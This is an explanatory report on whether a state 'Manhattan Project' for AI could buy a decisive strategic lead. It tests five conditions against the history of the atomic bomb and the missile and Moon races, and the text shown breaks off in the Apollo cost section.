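# Whether state military spending can buy a decisive lead in AI

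## The proposal and the five conditions it depends on

A state project in artificial intelligence (AI) is a government-funded and government-directed effort to build the most capable AI systems in the world. People often call it a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Others compare it with Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Supporters hope that a rich state, usually the United States, could spend enough to get so far ahead in AI that its rivals could no longer resist it. Much of the money would be military spending, or at least serve military ends.

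The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far more capable than that. They think superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, because AI systems could do the research that produces their successors. Much of the case for a state project depends on such a self-reinforcing burst of progress, known as an "intelligence explosion".

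### Who proposed it

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a government superintelligence project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure one. Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider public with his book-length essay "Situational Awareness", published on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he has a financial stake in the future he forecasts. He had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. By his account, relayed in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company saw as a leak.

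In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects Washington to change its mind suddenly, as it did in early 2020, when Congress went from near-indifference about Covid-19 to appropriating more than a tenth of national income within weeks. The trigger might be an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. A core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars of chips and power. He does not think this requires nationalisation. The companies might work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government.

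Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, not normative. That is hard to accept, since he also calls the project the only sane option and prefers an early start to a late one. Little of his argument is about money. He argues that only a state can protect the models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also wants a constitutional chain of command in place of a few chief executives, an authority able to make safety decisions at wartime speed, and a government that can hold an alliance of democracies together. He thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a state project. He expects the project to cost trillions of dollars, but he thinks private firms mainly lack protection and legitimacy.

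The proposal took official form five months later. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They suggested two concrete steps:

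- Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority class for defence orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of all others.

The plan would pay existing companies and give them priority, rather than set up a secret laboratory. The recommendation specifies no sum or deadline, and the Commission can only advise. The Commission also defines AGI unusually strictly, as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what Rendall and colleagues call superintelligence.

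The US Department of Energy, which grew in part out of the original Manhattan Project, took up the comparison next. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in February 2025, in a statement the department published as *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). The statement marked an event, co-hosted by OpenAI, where more than 1,000 government scientists tried out leading AI models. At a news conference the same day, Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Later that year he wrote on social media that the AI race was "the second Manhattan project", in a post covered in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

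In November 2025 President Trump gave the department a programme to go with the phrase. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) notes that officials also compared it with Apollo. But the Genesis Mission has a different purpose from the project the Commission described. To the extent that Congress funds it, it connects federal supercomputers and scientific datasets, trains models for scientific use, and applies them to problems such as fusion energy and critical materials. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese report on the programme, stresses that the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot. It reports that by July 2026 the department had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000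 applications, with universities leading 168 and companies 19. Federal commitments exceeded $5 billion.

The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October 2026, does not build models either. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which tasks the new body with coordinating federal dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is one of its four leaders. As of December 2026, then, the United States has no state project of the kind Aschenbrenner and the Commission meant, although officials use the name freely.

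Some people who want large public spending on AI reject the Manhattan model. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would pay for AI education, energy, safety research and alternative technical approaches, and would help ordinary businesses adopt AI. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, recommend an even less committed approach, in which the government spends now to keep its options open because nobody knows which path to superintelligence will work.

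### What it means to be ahead

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, private companies build these models, and most of those companies are American. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind, and no military laboratory is among the leaders. The heads of the companies also decide when to release a model. Gibbons (2026) compares this concentration of responsibility with the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, but notes that the heads of AI companies are private citizens. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts this with the atomic bomb project, which the US government started and oversaw throughout. A government that wanted a state project today would have to buy, direct or duplicate work that companies are already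 doing.

Money contributes to AI development mainly by buying training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. More training compute requires more chips running for longer, larger data centres and more electricity. Rendall and colleagues point out that, for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using ever more data and computing power. That record is the clearest reason to think that a very large budget might buy a very good model.

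A lead, also called the follower's lag, is the time a follower takes to match what the leader could already do. If one laboratory reaches some level of ability in January and a rival reaches it in August, the lead is seven months. Seven months is a small gap in ability when progress is slow and a large one when progress is fast, so the same lead can matter much more in one year than in another.

A lead can also disappear without any effort by the leader's rivals, because some developers release open-weight models. These developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. Every government can soon do whatever such a model can do.

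The proposal also depends on what kind of technology AI is. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people use and improve across most of the economy. They call the idea of a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. If they are right, the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most, even if another country had it first.

### From a better model to dominance

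The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the standard term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", a definition that Mateusz quotes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Whether a technology gives its holder this advantage depends on the circumstances, since one that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination can also be a much higher bar than destruction, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes. A state that can ruin its rival only by ruining itself does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

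Few supporters of a state project explicitly ask for complete world domination. Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats these as different names for the same idea. That seems a little hasty, since a country can have robust military superiority and still have to bargain. "Decisive lead" is therefore best kept for a lead that yields Bostrom's advantage or comes close to it.

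Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish between a better model, a stronger military and dominance over rivals. A better model is software that scores higher on tests or finishes harder tasks. A stronger military takes factories, weapons, training and time as well as software. Dominance also depends on what other states choose to do.

In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on competition with China, Aschenbrenner starts from the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition, with what he takes to be a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology, destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each calendar year would then bring ten or more years of progress at the ordinary rate, so a lead of two or three years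 would reproduce the gap of 1991. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the speed-up. Unless there is an intelligence explosion and factories can turn new designs into weapons at the same pace, a two-year lead amounts to only two years of ordinary progress.

The step from a stronger military to dominance is just as contestable. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disable even a rival's nuclear forces. Mateusz replies that being much more powerful has often not been enough, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He calls all three an "abject failure", which is too strong for Iraq, where the 2003 invasion did remove the government. Iraq can also be used to support either side. A technological lead decided a battle over Kuwait within days in 1991, but a wider lead after 2003 did not let the United States determine how Iraqis would govern themselves.

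A superpower starts closer to a decisive lead than a small AI project does, provided that the state, and not a company, holds the technology. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project, which might be quite small, could gain such a lead. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) remarked that the United States of 1945 might plausibly have dominated the world with its new bombs, but that it already had a large share of the world's power. A small group with the same weapon would have found it much harder.

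### The five conditions

For spending to buy a decisive lead, five things must hold.

1. The state must outspend everyone else, private companies included, because a budget that others can match gives it no advantage over them.
2. The extra money must speed progress, because a project that is waiting for ideas, chips or power stations can absorb a fortune without getting there sooner.
3. Copying must be costly for rivals, because otherwise the state pays for their progress along with its own.
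4. The state must control what it pays for, because a lead that a company can sell, publish or withhold belongs to the company.
5. The lead must turn into power over rivals, because a better model does not by itself make another government do anything.

Positions that sound alike differ on these conditions. The Commission's two measures, funding and priority in the supply chain, concern outspending rivals and the speed of progress. Aschenbrenner worries most about copying and control. Chessen and Martell support spending on the scale of Apollo, which they put at about $100 billion a year in today's terms, but deny that AGI would deliver a decisive advantage simply by existing. Some of the sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite doubt the condition on copying, because they think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the last condition.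 He argues that rivals could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

The conditions can also conflict. Secrecy makes copying harder, but researchers who cannot share results may progress more slowly. Chessen and Martell predict that trying to restrict knowledge of AGI would fail and hold the United States back. If any condition fails, the money might still buy better science, a stronger army or a richer economy, all of which a government may reasonably want, but it would not buy a decisive lead.

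All five conditions also apply to technologies other than AI. States have spent heavily to get ahead in nuclear weapons, spaceflight and computing, where the first military AI programmes began, and the results are known. This report tests the conditions on those cases first, then on the harder case of AI as of December 2026.

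## Nuclear weapons: what state money bought and how long the monopoly lasted

The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, mostly during the Second World War, and exploded the first one in July 1945. It had no nuclear-armed rival until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, so state money bought a lead of 49 months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the episode as something of a natural experiment, because five powers worked on a bomb during the war: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the American programme, with British help, produced one before the war ended.

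### What physicists knew before the money arrived

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei) and discovered that its nuclei broke into two lighter pieces, a process physicists named fission. Each fission releases energy and a few more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. After the news from Berlin, several others thought of it within about a week of one another. In April 1939 a team in Paris published measurements showing that uranium emits enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

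The difficulty was getting the right kind of uranium. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. A French physicist estimated in 1939 that a bomb would need tons of uranium. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, redid the calculation for nearly pure uranium-235 and arrived at a pound or two. In July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD put the amount at ten kilograms and thought a bomb was about two years away. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a history for the US Department of Energy, describes the committee's report as the turning point in the American effort.

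A second route opened at about the same time. In early 1941 Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley identified plutonium, an element that can be made by adding a neutron to uranium-238. By May they had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Plutonium also had the practical advantage of being a different element from uranium, so chemists could separate the two. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers can separate them only by using their mass difference of about 1%.

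All this cost the American government very little. It first spent $6,000, in February 1940, and Ord estimates that it spent only $15 million over the three years to autumn 1942. Some of the delay had nothing to do with money. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, filed the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

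### Paying for every route at once

By May 1942 the Americans had four candidate methods for producing bomb material and no good way to tell which would be fastest:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily, and repeats this over a long series of stages.
- Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more.
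- A centrifuge spins the gas, so that the heavier molecules collect towards the outside.
- A nuclear reactor, then called a "pile", runs a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium and turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium.

The decision fell largely to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who oversaw the scientific work for the government. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, Conant could back a single method and risk getting no bomb, or ask for a "Napoleonic" programme on all fronts that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He recommended pursuing all four methods, more from despair at the lack of consensus than from enthusiasm. President Roosevelt approved the programme on 17 June 1942, asking only whether the money was available.

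Paying for everything made sense if time mattered more than money. A project that tries one method after another loses a year or more with each failure, but one that tries them all at once has to wait only for the quickest. The project also overlapped stages of work that a manufacturer would normally do in order, going from the laboratory to a small pilot plant and only then to a full-sized one. In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to take the other three methods straight to full scale. On 1 December Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the world's first self-sustaining chain reaction.

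Haste caused problems at the plants, where Gosling describes intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting once trial runs began. The large budget also did not guarantee that the project picked the best technique. After the war, small teams got the centrifuge working with fairly minor changes, and it proved about 50 times more efficient than the other ways of separating uranium.

### The race with Germany

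The Americans hurried because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Albert Einstein had warned Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939 that the Germans might be working on a uranium bomb, and by 1942 Conant thought they might be ahead "by as much as a year". He reasoned that a dozen bombs on England might make an invasion possible, so even three months' delay could be fatal. His evidence was that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water, which reactor experiments could use, that German scientists had been working on the problem since at least 1940, and that Berlin had told its agents in America to look into atomic weapons. This was good evidence that Germany was interested in a bomb, but much weaker evidence that it was building the factories needed to make one.

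Germany decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942, the same month Roosevelt approved his, because a bomb would have come too late to affect the war and German arms production needed the materials and labour. German physicists had also misjudged the properties of graphite, which the American reactors relied on, and so depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. About half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others cited before 1933 had emigrated. The historian Alex Wellerstein (*The price of the Manhattan Project*, 2013) thinks these scientific troubles mattered less than the lack of factories. Germany never moved from laboratory research to industrial production, and without that step even a perfect understanding of chain reactions would not have produced a bomb.

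Ord thinks the Allies' race for the bomb was reasonable given what they knew, because a German monopoly would have been so terrible. That seems right for 1939 and 1942, but it is harder to excuse how little the Allies did to check on the German programme. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on it, given the trouble they took to sabotage its heavy water. The United States made a serious effort to find out only in the last year or so of the war in Europe, when it sent agents ahead of its advancing troops. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

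By then the project's justification no longer depended on Germany, and work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how a weapon meant to deter a German bomb became, with little debate, one for use against Japan, which had no bomb to deter.

### The plants and the priority powers

Most of the money went into making a few dozen kilograms of metal. The Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

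| Part of the project | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium separation) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
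| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge cost $512 million and the electromagnetic plant $478 million, each more than the whole of Hanford. Late in the war, engineers realised that each separation process worked best at a different level of enrichment. They ran the processes in series, starting with a new thermal diffusion plant, and output improved greatly. About 73% of the project's total spending went on construction rather than operation, and Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. The plants also used a lot of electricity, though estimates of how much differ widely. Gosling writes that the Oak Ridge works consumed one-seventh of all the power in the country. Wellerstein thinks figures of that size are too high, and cites a search of the electricity records that found about 0.9%.

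Money alone would not have built these plants in wartime, when every arms programme needed the same steel, machine tools and workers. The government therefore let Groves claim them first for urgent orders. According to the Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, part of the project's own history, officials kept the project's general rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. That rating was AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But Groves could give urgent individual orders the top rating, AAA. The head of the War Production Board reluctantly granted him this power in September 1942, two days after Groves's appointment. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to the electromagnetic plant, Groves wrote the letter himself for the other man to sign and threatened to go to the president. In a 1965 interview held by the National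 Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Conant called the rating one of the project's turning points. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission proposed for AI suppliers in 2024 is a similar power.

Groves's deputy also bought 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore that a mining executive had already shipped from the Belgian Congo to New York, and all the ore that remained in the Congo.

Given the material, the uranium bomb was fairly easy to design. It worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. A plutonium bomb was much harder to design because reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that can start the chain reaction too early and make a gun-type bomb fizzle. The designers at Los Alamos instead surrounded a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that crushed it from all sides at once. They tested this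 "implosion" design at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

### What it cost

Estimates of the total cost differ mainly because they end at different dates. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945, including $76 million for the aircraft and crews. Brookings gives $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, and official monthly accounts reach $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. All are far above what the planners expected. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, gave Roosevelt an estimate of about $400 million, a fifth of the eventual cost. The MAUD committee's earlier estimate was even less accurate. It put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American ones cost more than 40 times as much. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the spending, so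 Congress did not object. Bush had advised the president that defending the budget before a committee would ruin the secrecy.

Two different calculations put the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The project spent $939 million in 1944, the peak year, according to monthly accounts that a reader reproduced beneath Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost?* puts US GDP that year at about $224 billion, which makes the project's share 0.42%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* also gives 0.4% for the peak year, but it identifies that year as 1946, when spending had fallen to $281 million.

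The higher figure appears in a table by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, who lists 0.9% of GDP for 1945 and labels it single-year spending. But the $36 billion in his table, which is in 2025 dollars, corresponds to roughly $2 billion at the time. That is the cost of the whole project, and $2 billion divided by the 1945 GDP of $228 billion does come to 0.9%. Spending in 1945 itself was $610 million, or less than 0.3%. So 0.4% is the right number to set beside an annual budget, and 0.9% describes several years of spending as a share of one year's output. A budget of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, by the reckoning of Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*

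The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb at some point before August 1945. Even so, Ord calculates that the project cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

Dollars are a poor measure of the scientific work. Ord distinguishes "grind", which money and ordinary labour can buy, from "insight", which depends on a few very able people. Research and design took only 8% of the budget, but no government could have hired many more first-rate physicists at any price, because the supply was more or less fixed during the war. The United States had a lot of them because its universities were good and Hitler had driven so many out of Europe.

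### Why a state had to do it

No company would have built the bomb at its own expense. The only conceivable customer was a government, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A company would also have had nothing to sell until the bomb was finished. Ord compares a government's decision to pursue a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get anything. In 1942 nobody knew how much a government would have to spend to get a bomb. DuPont's managers resisted joining the project even as paid contractors. They pointed out that the chain reaction might not work and thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely, so Groves had to appeal to their patriotism.

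The bottleneck also suited a state, because it was a material that hardly existed and more factories would produce more of it. Success was easy to recognise too. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the historians and philosophers of science Martin and Halina observe that everyone involved knew after the July 1945 test that they had succeeded. They also argue that the hard physics was complete before the project began, so the money went into a well-defined engineering problem. The second claim is mostly right but slightly overstated, since in early 1942 nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, isolated pure plutonium or developed implosion.

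Martin and Halina concluded in 2019 that AI is a bad candidate for a crash programme because nobody understands the principles of intelligence. That objection is weaker now, because developers have improved their models for years by adding data and computing power without such understanding. Martin and Halina's point that success would be hard to recognise has held up better, since definitions of AGI differ widely and no single test would prove success the way the explosion at Alamogordo did.

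### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Espionage is the usual explanation for how quickly it did so. John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb in 1945. By one Soviet estimate, spies obtained 10,000 typed pages in total.

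Some of this material corrected mistakes that might have persisted for years. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors that mix the uranium uniformly with the moderator (the material that slows the neutrons), and had concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. In 1943 they learned from their spies that the Americans and British were planning reactors with natural uranium. They soon worked out for themselves that this could be done by placing lumps of uranium in a lattice within the moderator. They also learned about plutonium from espionage.

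Yet Ord reports that historians often estimate that leaks saved the Soviets only one to two years, though they admit nobody can be sure. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. Ord's dates support this. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, but the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. The Soviets spent much of the remaining time building what the leaked documents described.

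On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released the Smyth Report, a public account of the project that covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Groves wanted it published because scientists were about to return to their universities and would talk, and the report made clear what they could and could not discuss. The Soviets learned little from it that their spies had not already told them, though it helped to confirm reports they did not fully trust. It also accidentally drew their attention to reactor poisoning, a problem the Americans had meant to keep secret. The first edition contained a sentence about it that the second omitted, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line saw that the missing sentence must matter.

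The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built, which had been the most valuable secret. Governments that had hesitated to commit a large share of their industry to a speculative weapon no longer had to worry that it might prove impossible, and Stalin immediately expanded the Soviet programme.

The Soviets still had to mount the industrial effort. In 1943 their programme had about 20 scientists. By one estimate that Wellerstein cites, about 600,000 people eventually worked on the first Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to the American one. The United States and Britain had tried to keep uranium from rivals, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviets got round this partly by seizing uranium in defeated Germany, which the head of their programme thought brought their first plutonium reactor forward by a year.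 Low-grade ore is also too common for anyone to monopolise for long.

Of the four explanations, espionage and proof of feasibility affected how soon the Soviets got the bomb, and the Smyth Report made little difference to them. They got it at all because they were willing to build on an American scale. Britain's experience shows that knowledge was much less useful without production plants. British scientists had worked at every Manhattan Project site, so Britain had learned a great deal legitimately, yet it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union.

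### The countries that followed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a table of technology races, on which Ord bases a shorter one. These are Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers, with the lag behind the United States to the nearest calendar year:

| Country | First fission bomb | Lag | First fusion bomb | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 years | 1953 | 1 year |
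| Britain | 1952 | 7 years | 1957 | 5 years |
| France | 1960 | 15 years | 1968 | 16 years |
| China | 1964 | 19 years | 1967 | 15 years |

A fusion or hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a far larger one. The date of the first Soviet fusion bomb is debatable, because most of the energy in the 1953 test came from fission and the first true Soviet fusion bomb followed in 1955. On either date, the American lead in fusion bombs was shorter than the American lead in fission bombs. China tested a fusion bomb before France did, even though it had developed fission bombs later. A lead in one generation of the technology evidently did not carry over intact to the next.

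The United States did not try very hard to extend its initial lead. Spending fell by more than half between 1945 and 1946, workers left, and according to Wellerstein the programme languished until the late 1940s. He blames this partly on wartime secrecy, which had kept all but a handful of people from thinking about the postwar world. Policymakers came to believe that there was a single atomic "secret" and that the United States could keep its monopoly for a long time.

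### The bomb against the five conditions

The United States easily met the condition on outspending during the war. No firm was competing, and no other government spent nearly as much on the bomb. This was partly a matter of choice, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb and so could have found the money.

The money clearly also sped up progress. Spending in the last three years was more than 100 times that of the previous three, and it produced two working types of bomb. This was possible because physicists had already reduced most of the problem to factories, materials and labour.

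The condition on copying was only partly met. Copying the bomb was very expensive, even for a government that had the plans, which is why the lead lasted as long as four years. But the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, was able and willing to pay.

The government had nearly complete control over the weapon but much less over the knowledge of how to build it. It owned the plants and decided how to use the bombs. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use them on Japan without first giving it a fully informed chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him. The government was less successful at protecting the knowledge, and failed to stop Fuchs from passing documents to Moscow.

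Whether the lead gave the United States power over its rivals is the most doubtful of the five. Japan surrendered within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had just attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria, and historians cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but this was not enough to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

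## Missiles and the Moon: winning a race with a fixed finish line

Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, they competed to build rockets that could carry them between continents. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States did not fly an ICBM over its full range until 28 November 1958, so the Soviet lead was about 15 months. *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (Erickson, 2018) quotes Sergei Khrushchev, a missile engineer and the son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who explained the lead by saying that the Soviets had been in a great hurry and the Americans had not.

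After Sputnik, more people in every European country considered the Soviet Union the stronger power than considered the United States stronger. The Americans responded by building missiles as fast as they could and, four years later, by racing to the Moon.

### The missile gap

Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground. A CIA history (1975) traces the controversy over this "missile gap" to an intelligence estimate written just after Sputnik. American agencies then produced a series of forecasts, which appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and in two declassified U.S. State Department estimates, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

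| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet ICBM force | When the Soviets would have it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Already in place |

Even the last figure was somewhat high, as the CIA later acknowledged. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union only ever deployed the R-7 at six launch facilities, some of them at test ranges. The United States had about forty ICBMs in service by the autumn of 1961, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

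American analysts could monitor Soviet test flights, but they could not see into the factories or search the whole country for launch sites. They decided that missiles might be deployed even though they had no evidence of them, and used assumptions about what the Soviets could build and would want in place of the missing evidence. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he gave them because the threat was too important to leave out. Conant had made a similar mistake about the German bomb in 1942, when he treated signs of interest as signs of production.

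Soviet leaders decided around 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. The R-7 was a poor weapon. It normally took about ten hours to prepare for launch, and crews could hold it at maximum readiness for only about an hour because its liquid oxygen had to stay very cold. Khrushchev hid this weakness by boasting about missile production.

The American build-up continued after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. By the end of 1962 the United States had 200 ICBMs ready for use, at least twice the estimated Soviet force, and was aiming for more than 1,000, according to TIME.

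In the February 1960 estimate, the agencies also considered whether a lead in missiles could be decisive. They calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet ICBMs on launchers would very probably be enough to severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. But the Soviets would still have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, protected missiles, aircraft carriers and submarines. Most of the agencies concluded that Soviet planners would not regard this as "decisive military superiority" and would not pay for a crash programme to get it. Air Force intelligence disagreed. It thought the Soviets did want that kind of superiority, and predicted 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. The majority also predicted far too many missiles, but was right that no crash programme was under way.

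The same reasoning limited what the United States could do with its own lead. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of America's European allies, and it could attack the United States itself with bombers and submarines. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, but in return President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The American lead in ICBMs may have helped him, but so did the large American advantage in ships and aircraft around Cuba.

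### A goal with a date

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Kennedy asked that month whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". In May he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. The choice was shrewd because a landing required a much bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet head start mattered less than it would have in a race to, say, put a larger crew in orbit. NASA, the American space agency, had also been studying lunar landings since 1959, so it could respond quickly.

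The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Of this, $9.4 billion went to launch vehicles and $8.1 billion to spacecraft. The Congressional Research Service uses a lower NASA total of $19.4 billion, which probably leaves out most of the $5.2 billion spent on ground facilities, salaries and overhead.

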